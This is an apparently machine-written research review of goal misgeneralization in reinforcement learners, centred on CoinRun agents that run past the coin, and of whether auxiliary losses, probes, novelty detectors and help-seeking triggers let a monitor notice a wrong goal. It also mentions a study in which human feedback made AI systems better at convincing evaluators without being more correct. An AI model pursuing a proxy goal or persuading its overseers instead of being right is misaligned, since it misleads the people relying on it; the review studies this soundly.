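# Do Auxiliary Representation Objectives Help Reinforcement Learners Notice When Their Goal Is Wrong?

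## Wrong goals, auxiliary losses and what it takes to notice an error

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and learns by trial and error to earn more reward. An agent can become very good at this and still pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization, and it usually stays hidden until the agent meets a situation unlike those in its training. Auxiliary losses are extra training targets that make the agent's neural network learn more about its surroundings than the reward requires. Engineers mostly add them to speed up learning. Whether they also help anyone detect a wrong goal depends on what information about the world the network retains and what happens to that information afterwards.

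### The parts of a reinforcement learner

At each step the agent gets an observation, such as the pixels of one frame of a video game. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the usual layout, in which an encoder φ turns the observation o into a representation x = φ(o), a vector of internal activations much smaller than the image. The policy network, or actor, computes the next action from x. The value network, or critic, uses x to estimate the return, which is the sum of future rewards r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many agents have an actor and a critic that share one encoder.

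The actor and the critic take only the representation x as input. If two observations produce the same x, the agent behaves the same way in both, however different they look to a person. The reward shapes the encoder only through the errors that training passes back from the actor and the critic.

### CoinRun

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022). The agent plays CoinRun, a platform game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to the end wall. After 200 million training steps, the agent ran the levels competently. When the researchers then placed the coin in a random reachable spot, the agent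 generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

The intended goal was to reach the coin, but the agent pursued a proxy goal, moving right, which had coincided with the intended goal throughout training. The goal feature, the part of the situation that defines the intended goal, is the coin's position. That feature was redundant in the training levels because the end wall predicted the reward just as well.

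The critic had also gone wrong, but differently from the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, so an actor with the same proxy would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The two networks had learned different proxies despite sharing an encoder, which is a reason to be careful when talking about "the" goal of such an agent.

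The coin may still have had some influence. An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy blind to the coin would do so. Their agent misgeneralized somewhat less often than the blind policy. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found a similarly small gap, with its standard agent getting the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The replication suggests that the standard agent may simply be better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one test level, that agent kept jumping against the right wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

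### Wrong goals, incompetence and bad rewards

Many agents fail in new situations without having a wrong goal. In CoinRun, for example, changing the contrast of the image makes the agent lose its ability to play, according to conference slides by Langosco and colleagues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows a single agent failing both through lost ability and through a wrong goal. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know, and in training it shared the world with an expert bot that took the right route. When the researchers flipped its observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong route, the agent navigated the obstacles skillfully but followed the bot from one penalty to the next. The second failure was far worse, because following the anti-expert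 scored well below zero, while standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Langosco and colleagues formally distinguish goal misgeneralization from incompetence by comparing two probabilities of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that an agent pursuing a given reward function would have produced τ, averaged over possible reward functions. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability that a "device", a fixed rule for responding to inputs with no goal behind it, would have produced τ, averaged over possible devices. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). The test worked well on hand-built trajectories in a small grid world, giving a probability of 0.9999 that the misgeneralizing trajectory came from an agent and 0.0674 for the incompetent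 one. The computation becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they judge by watching what the agent does.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the model must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would teach it the task much faster than training from scratch. An agent whose encoder had lost the coin entirely might fail this condition, because it would have to relearn part of its vision before it could chase coins. This report uses the looser definition, which requires only that the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for.

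Wrong goals of this kind are systematic, not just noise that looks purposeful. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects they had never had to choose between. They fitted one score per object to each agent's choices. For 89.73% of the pairs held out from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training had required such consistency.

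Greater competence doesn't correct a wrong goal either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world changes and one of reward. Improving the world model should make the agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, it can also make outcomes worse, because the agent plans more effectively toward the wrong goal. Several auxiliary losses train a network to predict how its world changes, so this risk applies directly to them.

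A badly specified reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates it with an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. The feedback favored the unwanted behavior in that experiment, but the reward in CoinRun was right, because the agent got it only for touching the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how the agent scores on the reward it was trained on. An agent exploiting a misspecified reward scores highly, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two can occur together.

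Goal misgeneralization is possible when too few training situations separate the proxy goal from the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Training in such a level can never favor another policy over one that pursues the proxy perfectly. In a distinguishing situation, the two goals require different behavior, such as when a coin sits on a ledge that the agent would otherwise jump past. CoinRun's ordinary training levels contain no such situations.

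### What an auxiliary loss adds

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Ordinary reinforcement learning has one, L_RL, which falls as the actor earns more reward and the critic's estimates improve. An auxiliary loss joins it in a weighted sum:

L = L_RL + λ · L_aux

When the designer sets λ to zero, the agent trains on reward alone. As λ grows, L_aux has more influence on the shared encoder, and the representation comes to carry information that helps with the auxiliary target as well as with reward. Echchahed and Castro give a general form with several auxiliary terms, each with its own weight. They warn that no theory guarantees a benefit for the main task and that the weights need tuning.

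Three families of auxiliary loss matter here. A reconstruction loss penalizes errors in rebuilding the observation from the representation. A contrastive loss rewards telling matching pairs of observations from pairs that do not match. A matching pair might be two altered views of one frame, or a frame and one that came shortly after. A self-predictive loss penalizes errors in predicting the network's own next representation, rather than the next observation.

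In the CoinRun training levels, L_RL does not favor encoding the coin over encoding the wall. An auxiliary loss might, since none of these targets depends on reward. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) hints at this. It added a self-predictive loss to the critic of a reinforcement learning algorithm, and this loss had the most varied effect of all the algorithm's design choices. It was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that the loss helps the critic retain information when the reward signal is uninformative, but this is a guess about retention based on a result about learning. Much of the literature on auxiliary losses similarly measures something other than what we would like to know about goals.

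### Probes and transfer

Echchahed and Castro note that the most common way to judge a representation is to let an agent use it and look at the score. Training scores can't show whether an encoder keeps a redundant goal feature such as the coin, because an agent that runs to the right does equally well in the training levels either way. Two other tests come closer to showing this.

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains on frozen activations to predict some fact, such as whether the coin lies to the left of the agent. "Frozen" means that the encoder's weights stay fixed, so the probe can use only information already in the activations. Most probes are linear, which limits how much of the prediction the probe itself can compute. Raw accuracy can be high simply because one answer is common, so *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports recovery, (acc − maj)/(1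 − maj), where acc is the probe's accuracy on held-out data and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent answer. If the coin is to the right in 80% of frames, a probe with 90% accuracy has a recovery of 0.5, which is half the possible improvement over majority guessing.

Good probing work also checks that the agent, rather than the probe, has computed the feature. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes to test whether the activations of an agent playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban encoded the directions in which it would later push the boxes. It compared these probes with ones trained on the raw observation. Probes for "coin nearby" in CoinRun also need testing on levels with scattered coins, because the coin is always beside the wall in the training levels and a probe could score perfectly there by detecting only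 the wall.

Even if a probe can clearly decode the coin's position from an agent's activations, the agent could still never use that information. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes what a probe can extract from what affects the model's behavior, and testing the latter requires an intervention. *When Does Reward Teach State?* describes one for reinforcement learners, which edits the activations along the direction the probe has found and checks whether the agent's preferred action changes as it should, compared with a random edit of the same size.

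In a transfer test, a researcher reuses the learned representation on a task with a different reward, for instance by freezing the CoinRun encoder and training a new policy on levels where the coin may be anywhere. The usual measure is sample efficiency, or how little experience the new policy needs to reach a given score. Success shows that the information is present in a form a policy can learn from, which a probe does not establish. If the encoder keeps training, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may have quickly relearned what it had lost. In either case, the test evaluates a new policy trained on new rewards, and without further training the old policy may still run past the coin.

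### Four steps of noticing

Since "noticing" a wrong goal can mean many things, it helps to break it into four steps.

1. The representation encodes the goal feature. Something in the activations differs according to where the coin is.
2. A change in that feature registers as unusual, compared with what occurred in training.
3. The oddity is tied to the goal and not to mere novelty. A new background and a moved coin are both new, but only the coin bears on what the agent ought to do.
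4. Something acts on it. The agent changes course or stops, a monitor reading its activations raises an alarm, or a person steps in.

Each step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. A novelty detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data, may complete the second step but flag every unfamiliar background in the same way. More fundamentally, if the training levels fit "reach the coin" and "go right" equally well, the third step requires information from outside those levels to establish that the coin is what matters.

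The sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues kept following the anti-expert despite clear evidence that this was a mistake. Its observations included its past reward, so every penalty for doing so was part of its input. Its behavior alone does not show why it continued. The penalties may never have reached the representation in usable form, or they may have been represented but had no effect on the policy.

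There are also ways to notice the error without using the network's representation. A person watching the screen can see the coin, and a detector that works on raw pixels at least has the coin in its input, so a better encoder helps neither of them. Auxiliary losses can matter only where the agent or a monitor relies on the network's own activations, and they most directly affect the first step.

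Researchers differ on whether that effect helps agents catch wrong goals. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues found that their CoinRun agents tended to ask for help only after going wrong. They suspect that training on reward alone leaves the coin out of the representation, so that nothing built on it can detect the change. Surveys such as Echchahed and Castro's and *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) present auxiliary losses chiefly as a way to learn faster and better, and on this view a good encoder should discard detail the task does not need. A third possibility is that the activations already encode the coin but the policy has learned the wrong goal, in which case retaining more information would not stop the agent from running to the right.

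## The view that training on reward alone discards what an agent needs to notice

This view starts from the way reward trains an encoder. Suppose a critic estimates the return G from two features, c for "coin in view" and w for "end wall in view", each either 0 or 1, using learned weights a and b. Its squared error is (G − ac − bw)². Training changes a in proportion to the derivative of that error:

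∂/∂a (G − ac − bw)² = −2c(G − ac − bw)

If the network learns the wall first, so that bw = G while a is still zero, the bracket and the derivative are both zero. The coin then never gets any weight, and no error signal reaches the part of the encoder that would compute c. The network probably does learn the wall first, because the wall is large and the coin covers only a few pixels.

Brown and Young saw something similar in maze agents that they trained on one goal object and then on another. If the second object shared a feature with the first (a red diamond after a red cross, for example), the agents came to value the new feature much less than when the two objects had nothing in common. The shared feature already predicted the reward, so the new one added little information. But this evidence comes from the agents' choices, and an agent can fail to value a feature that its network still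 encodes. Trinh and colleagues make the stronger claim that the feature is missing from the network's activations.

### Asking an expert for help

Trinh and colleagues assume that a deployed agent will eventually meet situations its training did not cover, and they tested whether a misgeneralizing agent could recognize such a situation and ask for help. They trained a "weak" agent on ordinary CoinRun levels with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the actor-critic algorithm Langosco and colleagues used. They expected this agent to learn the usual wrong goal, which Shah and colleagues had also reproduced. They then trained an "expert" agent on levels with scattered coins to stand in for a human supervisor. The weak agent played scattered-coin levels from 1,000 random seeds, and whenever a trigger fired, the expert chose the action for that one time step.

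A trigger that fired at every step would do very well, because the expert would play the whole level. Trinh and colleagues therefore compared triggers at settings where the agent asked for help equally often. They set each trigger's thresholds from values recorded on the ordinary levels, so the agent might ask, for example, whenever its confidence fell below the 20th percentile of those values.

The first five triggers used the probabilities that the weak agent assigned to its possible actions. It asked for help when one of these measures crossed the threshold:

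- the probability of its most likely action was low;
- the highest logit, the raw score from which the network computes a probability, was low;
- the probability of the action it had actually drawn was low;
- the logit of that action was low;
- the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the actions, was high.

All five triggers got the agent to the coin more often than no help did, even when it asked for help very rarely, and the five did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent mostly asked at the wrong time, when it was at the far right wall, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, which was the one real difference from training. A threshold at the pth percentile of the training values also fired on very nearly p% of steps in the test levels, so moving the coin hardly changed how often the agent was unsure.

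Trinh and colleagues suggest that at the wall the agent may realize that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that the agent had little experience of standing there with the game still running, because in training the level ended as soon as it touched the coin beside the wall. It could be unsure what to do next without having any notion of a coin.

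The researchers next tried Deep-SVDD, a novelty detector. It trains a network to map familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere, then scores each new input by its distance from the sphere's center. They fitted it to observations the weak agent had collected in ordinary levels. One version used the raw image, and another used the activations of the weak agent's penultimate layer, just before the action scores. They expected the detector to give a coin in mid-level a high score, because that never appeared in training.

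The detector on activations clearly beat the uncertainty triggers, while the detector on images barely did. An agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step did about as well as the detectors and significantly better than the uncertainty triggers. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked well because some fall early in a level, when the expert can still steer the agent to the coin. The detector on activations also spread its requests over the level, and the researchers found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the uncertainty triggers therefore probably came from asking earlier, not from recognizing anything about the coin.

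### Policies trained on the test levels

These results left open whether any method could do much better than chance. To find out, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two "skyline" policies directly on the scattered-coin levels. At each step, a skyline chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. Nobody could use such a policy in practice, because it needs training in the situations that are supposed to be unforeseen, but it shows roughly how much room there is for improvement. Both skylines far outperformed every other method, and even the expert playing alone.

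The skyline given the image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and 0% when it was absent. The skyline given only the weak agent's penultimate activations asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. Its requests clustered near ledges, where the agent had to choose whether to jump and how far. Coins often lay on ledges in these levels, so asking there worked well for a policy that could not locate the coin.

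Trinh and colleagues infer from this that the activations do not capture the coin's existence. The two skylines had the same reward and the same choice of actions but different inputs. The one with the image learned to use the coin, so the coin was evidently useful for deciding when to ask. If the activations had encoded it in an accessible form, the other skyline should have learned to use it too. If they did not encode it, no trigger that relied on them could have recognized a moved coin, however well designed. The researchers think the coin is missing from the activations because PPO fails to capture parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward, and they call for better internal representations so that agents can detect anomalies earlier.

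The comparison between the skylines is much better evidence than the failure of Deep-SVDD, because the detector on images also failed even though the coin was certainly in its input.

### How much the skylines can prove

Trinh and colleagues do not report results from a probe trained only to predict the coin, which would have tested their inference directly. A skyline instead learns whatever earns reward. Once asking for help near ledges brings in most of the available reward, the skyline has little to gain from extracting information about the coin, even if that information is present. The weak agent may likewise have ignored the coin because relying on the wall already earned it enough reward.

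The skyline with the image did learn to use the coin, although it too could have relied on ledges. This suggests that the coin was at least harder to extract from the activations than from the image, but it doesn't show that the coin was absent from the activations, so the paper's abstract goes too far in suggesting that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin "at all".

The policy made requests less than half as often when the coin was present. The activations it received as input must therefore have carried something correlated with the coin, though perhaps only the shape of the surrounding terrain, because otherwise the two rates would have been equal. The lower rate is odd if coins often lie on ledges, since a policy that makes requests near ledges might then be expected to make more of them with the coin present. Ledges may be more common where the coin is out of view,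 but the reported averages are not enough to tell.

The detector and the skyline were also limited to the penultimate layer. That layer supplies the action scores, so it is likely to have lost information irrelevant to the action. Earlier layers could still encode the coin. A monitor can read any layer, and a network that encodes the coin but later loses it needs a different remedy from one that never detects it.

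### What the critic and the wall reveal

Langosco and colleagues found that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's output, which fits the view that the encoder discards information about the coin. The policy and the critic share that encoder, so the loss would explain why neither responded to the coin.

The permeable wall experiment shows the weakness of that reasoning. The critic's value estimate peaked just in front of the wall, so the shared network must encode the wall, yet the actor always ran straight through it. An observer who saw only the actor might wrongly conclude that its representation contained no wall. In the same way, the shared activations could encode the coin even though neither the actor nor the critic uses it.

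Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which mark the pixels the value estimate is most sensitive to. The maps highlighted the end wall and occasionally the coin. The researchers conclude that the wall appears to matter more, though the coin may still matter somewhat. This is compatible with their test of the critic, since the coin's average effect can be close to zero if it raises the estimate in some images and lowers it in others.

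The agent's slight lead over a policy blind to the coin is also a weak hint that it may be somewhat sensitive to the coin, provided that the blind policy was equally good at staying alive. The baseline in the replication, *CoinRun*, was not, because it switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. A better test would be to run the same agent through the same levels with and without the coin drawn on the screen, and check whether its path changed.

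### A coin detector in an earlier agent

Two years before Langosco and colleagues' paper, Hilton, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) examined a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision*. The agent had been trained with PPO on reward alone for around 2 billion time steps. They reduced the activations of the third of its five convolutional layers to a small number of directions, each a weighted combination of the layer's channels. They labeled each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. Some directions responded to buzzsaws or enemies, and one responded strongly to coins.

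The coin direction seems to have affected the value estimate. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The shape was next to a wall, which matters because coins and long walls appeared together at the end of every level, so the network could estimate value correctly without separating their effects. Hilton and colleagues give a toy example in which the estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. A network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both would give the right estimate in every training level, but they would give very different values to a coin on its own.

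This agent had the wrong goal too. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about an early version of the CoinRun experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran the published network in levels with scattered coins. The agent ignored the coin and went right, except when it ran into the coin by accident. So an agent trained on reward alone can have a coin detector in its middle layers and still run past the coin. A maze-solving agent discussed later also encodes the target it ignores. Reward-only training does not always remove the goal feature, at least not from every layer.

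However, the detector may not have worked properly once the coin had moved. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to the scattered-coin levels, the coin mostly lost its positive contribution to the value estimate. Several directions responded to patches containing coins, in some cases together with buzzsaws or colored ground, but none detected coins regardless of their surroundings. They called the results "somewhat inconclusive". The network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but perhaps it had only learned to detect a coin in its usual place.

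Jacob Hilton, the earlier study's lead author, raised several problems in his comments on jbkjr and Langosco's post. The network had learned on the original version of CoinRun, which shows the agent's speed as gray squares in a corner of the image. The scattered-coin levels came from a later version without the squares, so the test changed more than the coin's position. Hilton and colleagues had found that the coin direction also responded to one of the squares, so removing them could have affected the detector itself. jbkjr and Langosco had also used the new levels to choose which directions to examine, and the old coin direction might still have contributed to the value estimate, but too weakly to be selected. Hilton suggested choosing the directions in the original levels and then measuring their effect in the new ones.

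He suggested two possible reasons why the coin's contribution had fallen. The coin direction might respond less to a moved coin, which would be a failure in the lower part of the network, or it might respond as before while the upper layers gave it less weight. He guessed that both were happening and recommended checking. Better representations could fix the first problem, but in the second case anyone monitoring the middle layers could already find the information there.

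The earlier study also shows that a search of this kind can easily miss information. When Hilton and colleagues edited their network to remove the buzzsaw direction, the share of levels that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the share was 32.20%. The edited agent still avoided many buzzsaws, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. Hilton and colleagues did not run the same test for the coin.

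### From a missing coin to richer representations

Even if Trinh and colleagues are right that no useful information about the coin reaches their agent's penultimate layer, their remedy is untested, because they did not train an agent with an auxiliary loss or any other method of enriching its representation. Hilton and colleagues had earlier mentioned auxiliary predictive losses as a possible way to make reinforcement learners easier to interpret, but only as a question for further research.

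Trinh and colleagues' results with images give some reason to doubt this view. No representation of a frame can contain more information than the frame itself, yet Deep-SVDD did about as well as asking at random when it was given the images. The skyline, given the same images, asked for help at the right moments. It had been rewarded in levels where the coin had moved, so it could learn that the coin mattered. Deep-SVDD had only a record of what was normal, in which a coin counted for no more than any other few pixels. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, found that access to raw observations improved help-seeking policies in 15 of 19 environments, but the same caution applies because those policies had also trained under test conditions. To help a detector without such training, an auxiliary loss would have to make the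 coin stand out more than it does in the image, not merely preserve it.

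## The view that auxiliary losses are for learning speed and should discard detail

Most researchers who add auxiliary losses to reinforcement learners do so because reward gives a network very little to learn from, not to help it notice a wrong goal. A CoinRun agent earns at most one reward per level, so almost every frame has a reward of zero. An auxiliary task such as predicting what comes next supplies an error signal at every step. Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) argued in *Loss is its own Reward* that learning a representation is the bottleneck in reinforcement learning. They trained agents on Atari video games, destroyed the output layers that produced the actions and value estimates, and trained the agents again. The agents regained their skill far faster than they had first acquired it, which suggests that much of the original training had gone into learning to represent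 what was on the screen.

Many researchers also think a good representation should leave out some information. Echchahed and Castro write that too little information keeps an agent from finding the best policy, but that too much can slow its learning. For example, a self-driving car needs to represent pedestrians and traffic lights but not the color of the buildings. By this standard, a representation should discard anything that does not affect the return, which could include the coin in CoinRun's training levels.

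These researchers were not writing about wrong goals, so the conclusion that auxiliary losses will not help anyone notice one is inferred from what the methods aim for and what the experiments measure. Some hoped for more than faster learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) hypothesized that an agent able to control its future experiences flexibly could achieve any goal it was given.

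### The reported gains

Shelhamer and colleagues first trained their encoders on 100,000 steps of random play, with targets such as spotting a frame that did not belong in a sequence. Ordinary reinforcement learning then reached 95% of the best return 1.4 times as fast on average. The benefit came mostly early in training. With several targets combined, the area under the learning curve was 2.7 times the baseline's over the first 10 million updates, but only 1.3 times over all 60 million. Reconstruction with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, usually hurt performance, and in the game BeamRider it reduced the final return to 51% of the baseline's.

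Jaderberg and colleagues trained their agent, UNREAL, to predict whether a reward was about to arrive. They also trained extra policies to change the pixels in each patch of the screen as much as possible. These policies never controlled the agent and only helped train the shared encoder. In a set of three-dimensional mazes, UNREAL averaged 87% of expert human performance, compared with 54% for the same agent without these additions, and it learned about ten times as fast. It also beat a version with a reconstruction loss. On Atari, it averaged 880% of expert human performance.

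Later work focused on agents with very little experience. *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) used a contrastive loss that treats two random crops of the same few frames as a match and crops of other frames as non-matches. After 100,000 steps, its median score was 1.9 times that of the leading earlier method on simulated robot control and 1.2 times that of earlier methods on Atari. But *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) cites follow-up results suggesting that most of CURL's benefit came from altering the images rather than from the contrastive loss.

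Schwarzer and colleagues' own method, SPR, trains a network to predict its own representations up to five steps ahead, given the actions the agent takes. The loss is

L_SPR = −Σₖ cos(ŷ_{t+k}, y_{t+k}),

where ŷ is the prediction, y is the encoding of what actually came next, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. After 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, SPR reached a median score of 0.415 across 26 Atari games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. This was 55% above the previous best. Image alteration mattered here too, since without it SPR scored only about as well as the previous best method.

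Many recent agents include a self-predictive loss, but the gain depends heavily on the setting. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* found the loss crucial in some environments and harmful in others. Removing it made little difference overall when the agent learned from batches of 131,072 steps, but hurt performance more when the agent had less data, in batches of 32,768. The paper suggests that the extra objective may interfere with learning when the reward signal is already informative.

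That pattern fits the idea that auxiliary losses substitute for experience. It does not show whether they also preserve information the agent does not need to earn reward. More ordinary CoinRun levels would help an agent learn faster, but the coin would be at the wall in all of them. An auxiliary loss could therefore change what an agent's encoder keeps even if the agent has plenty of data and the loss does not improve its score.

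### Methods that merge states

Some methods are designed to discard information, and their theory specifies what can safely go. The central idea is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent next states. An agent loses nothing by treating them as one state. Since exact equivalence is rare, Echchahed and Castro describe a distance that measures how far two states s and u are from it:

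d(s, u) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(u, a)| + γ W(P(·|s, a), P(·|u, a)) ]

The first term is the difference in immediate reward for action a. The second compares the distributions over next states, where W is the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The optimal values of two states can't differ by more than d, so states that are close under d are about equally good.

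Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, turned a similar idea into two losses for neural networks. One penalizes errors in predicting the reward from the representation, and the other penalizes errors in predicting the next representation. Their motivating example is the game Pong. A frame contains 33,600 pixel values, but a player needs only the positions and velocities of three objects. For policies whose value changes smoothly across the representation, they proved that

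|Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ K · distance(φ(s₁), φ(s₂)) + 2(L_R + γK L_P)/(1 − γ),

where Q is the expected return after taking action a, K limits how steeply values can change, and L_R and L_P are the worst reward and transition errors over all states and actions. If both errors are zero and two states have the same representation, the right-hand side is zero, so their values must be equal. The encoder therefore never merges states of different value. The theorem does not stop it from merging states of equal value, which is the purpose of the method.

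### How a moved coin disappears

For example, a coin can be a redundant goal feature in a corridor of four cells with a wall after the fourth. The agent can step left or right, and entering the coin's cell gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. In training, the coin is always in cell 4. Suppose the agent is in cell 2, with the coin in cell 4 in state s and in cell 3 in state u. Stepping right gives a reward of 0 in s and 10 in u, so d(s, u) is at least 10 and a perfect bisimulation encoder would represent the two states differently.

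But u never occurs in training. Suppose the encoder records only the agent's cell, so that φ(s) = 2. A reward model that predicts 10 for stepping right from cell 3, and 0 otherwise, makes no mistakes in the training levels. Neither does a transition model that moves the agent by one cell, so both of Gelada and colleagues' losses are zero on the training data. At test time φ(u) is also 2, so the network makes the same predictions for u as for s, including no reward for stepping onto the coin.

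The theorem does not rule this out, because it depends on errors over all states, and the reward model is wrong by 10 in u. Gelada and colleagues prove similar results for errors averaged over a particular distribution of states, which a network can learn from. A state that never occurs does not affect that average.

An encoder that recorded the coin's cell as well would also bring both losses to zero, so the losses allow the merger without requiring it. A method that trains directly on bisimulation distance can require a merger. Suppose that in training the coin sometimes lies on the floor of cell 4 and sometimes hangs just above it, and that the agent touches it either way. Each action then has equivalent consequences in both cases, so d = 0. The loss penalizes the squared difference between d and the distance between the two representations, so recording the coin's height increases the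 loss. If the coin hung so high in a later level that the agent had to jump to reach it, the agent would need to know its height.

A wrong policy can also help remove evidence of its own mistake from the agent's representation. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) notes that ordinary bisimulation is often too pessimistic because it compares all actions, including bad ones. A common alternative compares only what happens under a given policy. Suppose a few training levels start the agent in cell 3 with the coin behind it, in cell 1 or cell 2, and the agent always goes right. It never gets a reward in either case, so the policy-dependent version merges the two states. Ordinary bisimulation would separate them, since stepping left gives a reward of 10 when the coin is in cell 2 and nothing when it is in cell 1.

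Researchers know that merging states can go too far. Echchahed and Castro describe a related failure when rewards are sparse or nearly constant, in which early experience looks so uniform that the encoder wrongly treats different states as equivalent. One remedy they report includes an auxiliary task, predicting the action that led from one state to the next, to stop the encoder from discarding too much.

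### Searching for the best loss

If the aim is to learn quickly, a computer can look for the best auxiliary loss by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) searched a space of about 7.5 × 10²⁰ possible losses. Each loss trains the network to use some of the states, actions and rewards from a short stretch of experience to predict others. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly trained agents with 100 candidate losses, kept the best quarter and altered them to make new candidates. It ranked the losses by the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final score.

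The winning loss predicts the next two states and two rewards from one state and three actions. On a pole-balancing task that played no part in the search, it scored 815 out of 1,000 after 100,000 steps, against 582 for CURL. The researchers also compared the average score of candidates that contained a given pattern with the average of those that did not:

| Pattern in the loss | Cheetah, images | Reacher, images | Walker, images | Cheetah, vectors | Hopper, vectors | Quadruped, vectors |
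|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next state | +1 | +28* | +22 | +94* | +16* | −28 |
| Recover the same state's encoding | +42* | +71* | +14 | −50* | −26* | −82* |
| Predict the reward | −31* | +38* | −8 | −33* | −11* | −114* |
| Infer the action taken | −76* | +3 | +30* | −109* | −32* | −105* |

*Difference in average score; an asterisk marks p < 0.05. "Vectors" are direct readings such as joint positions and speeds.*

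Training agents to recover the same state's encoding helped those that learned from images and hurt those that learned from vectors. This task differs from the reconstruction loss defined earlier because the network never rebuilds pixels. The paper's explanation is that the image agents saw randomly cropped frames, so they had to extract something meaningful to match the encodings, while the vector agents saw unaltered observations and learned nothing useful from the task. The comparisons are rough because the evolutionary search had already favored certain combinations and gave each candidate only one training run. Still, a loss that speeds up learning from images can slow it down when the observations are already compact.

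### Balancing reward against the picture

*HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied how much weight each target should get, mainly using DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of its world and practices inside it. The model rebuilds the image and predicts the reward from one shared representation. The image loss adds up errors over every pixel, whereas the reward is a single number, so the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller. Giving the reward loss 10 or 100 times more weight made the agent learn simulated robot tasks considerably faster. Removing the image loss made results worse and more erratic.

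A network can reconstruct images and still get an important object wrong. In a task where a robot arm had to pull up a lever, the default model learned a spurious correlation between the arm's movements and the lever's. When the arm failed to lift the lever, the model predicted the wrong movements and rewards. Raising the weight on reward fixed this and made the true state of the environment easier to predict from the representation. Reconstruction may also fail to preserve the small coin in CoinRun, but raising the weight on reward would not fix the problem there. In the lever task, the reward depended on whether the lever had moved, whereas in CoinRun's training levels a network can predict the reward equally well from the wall.

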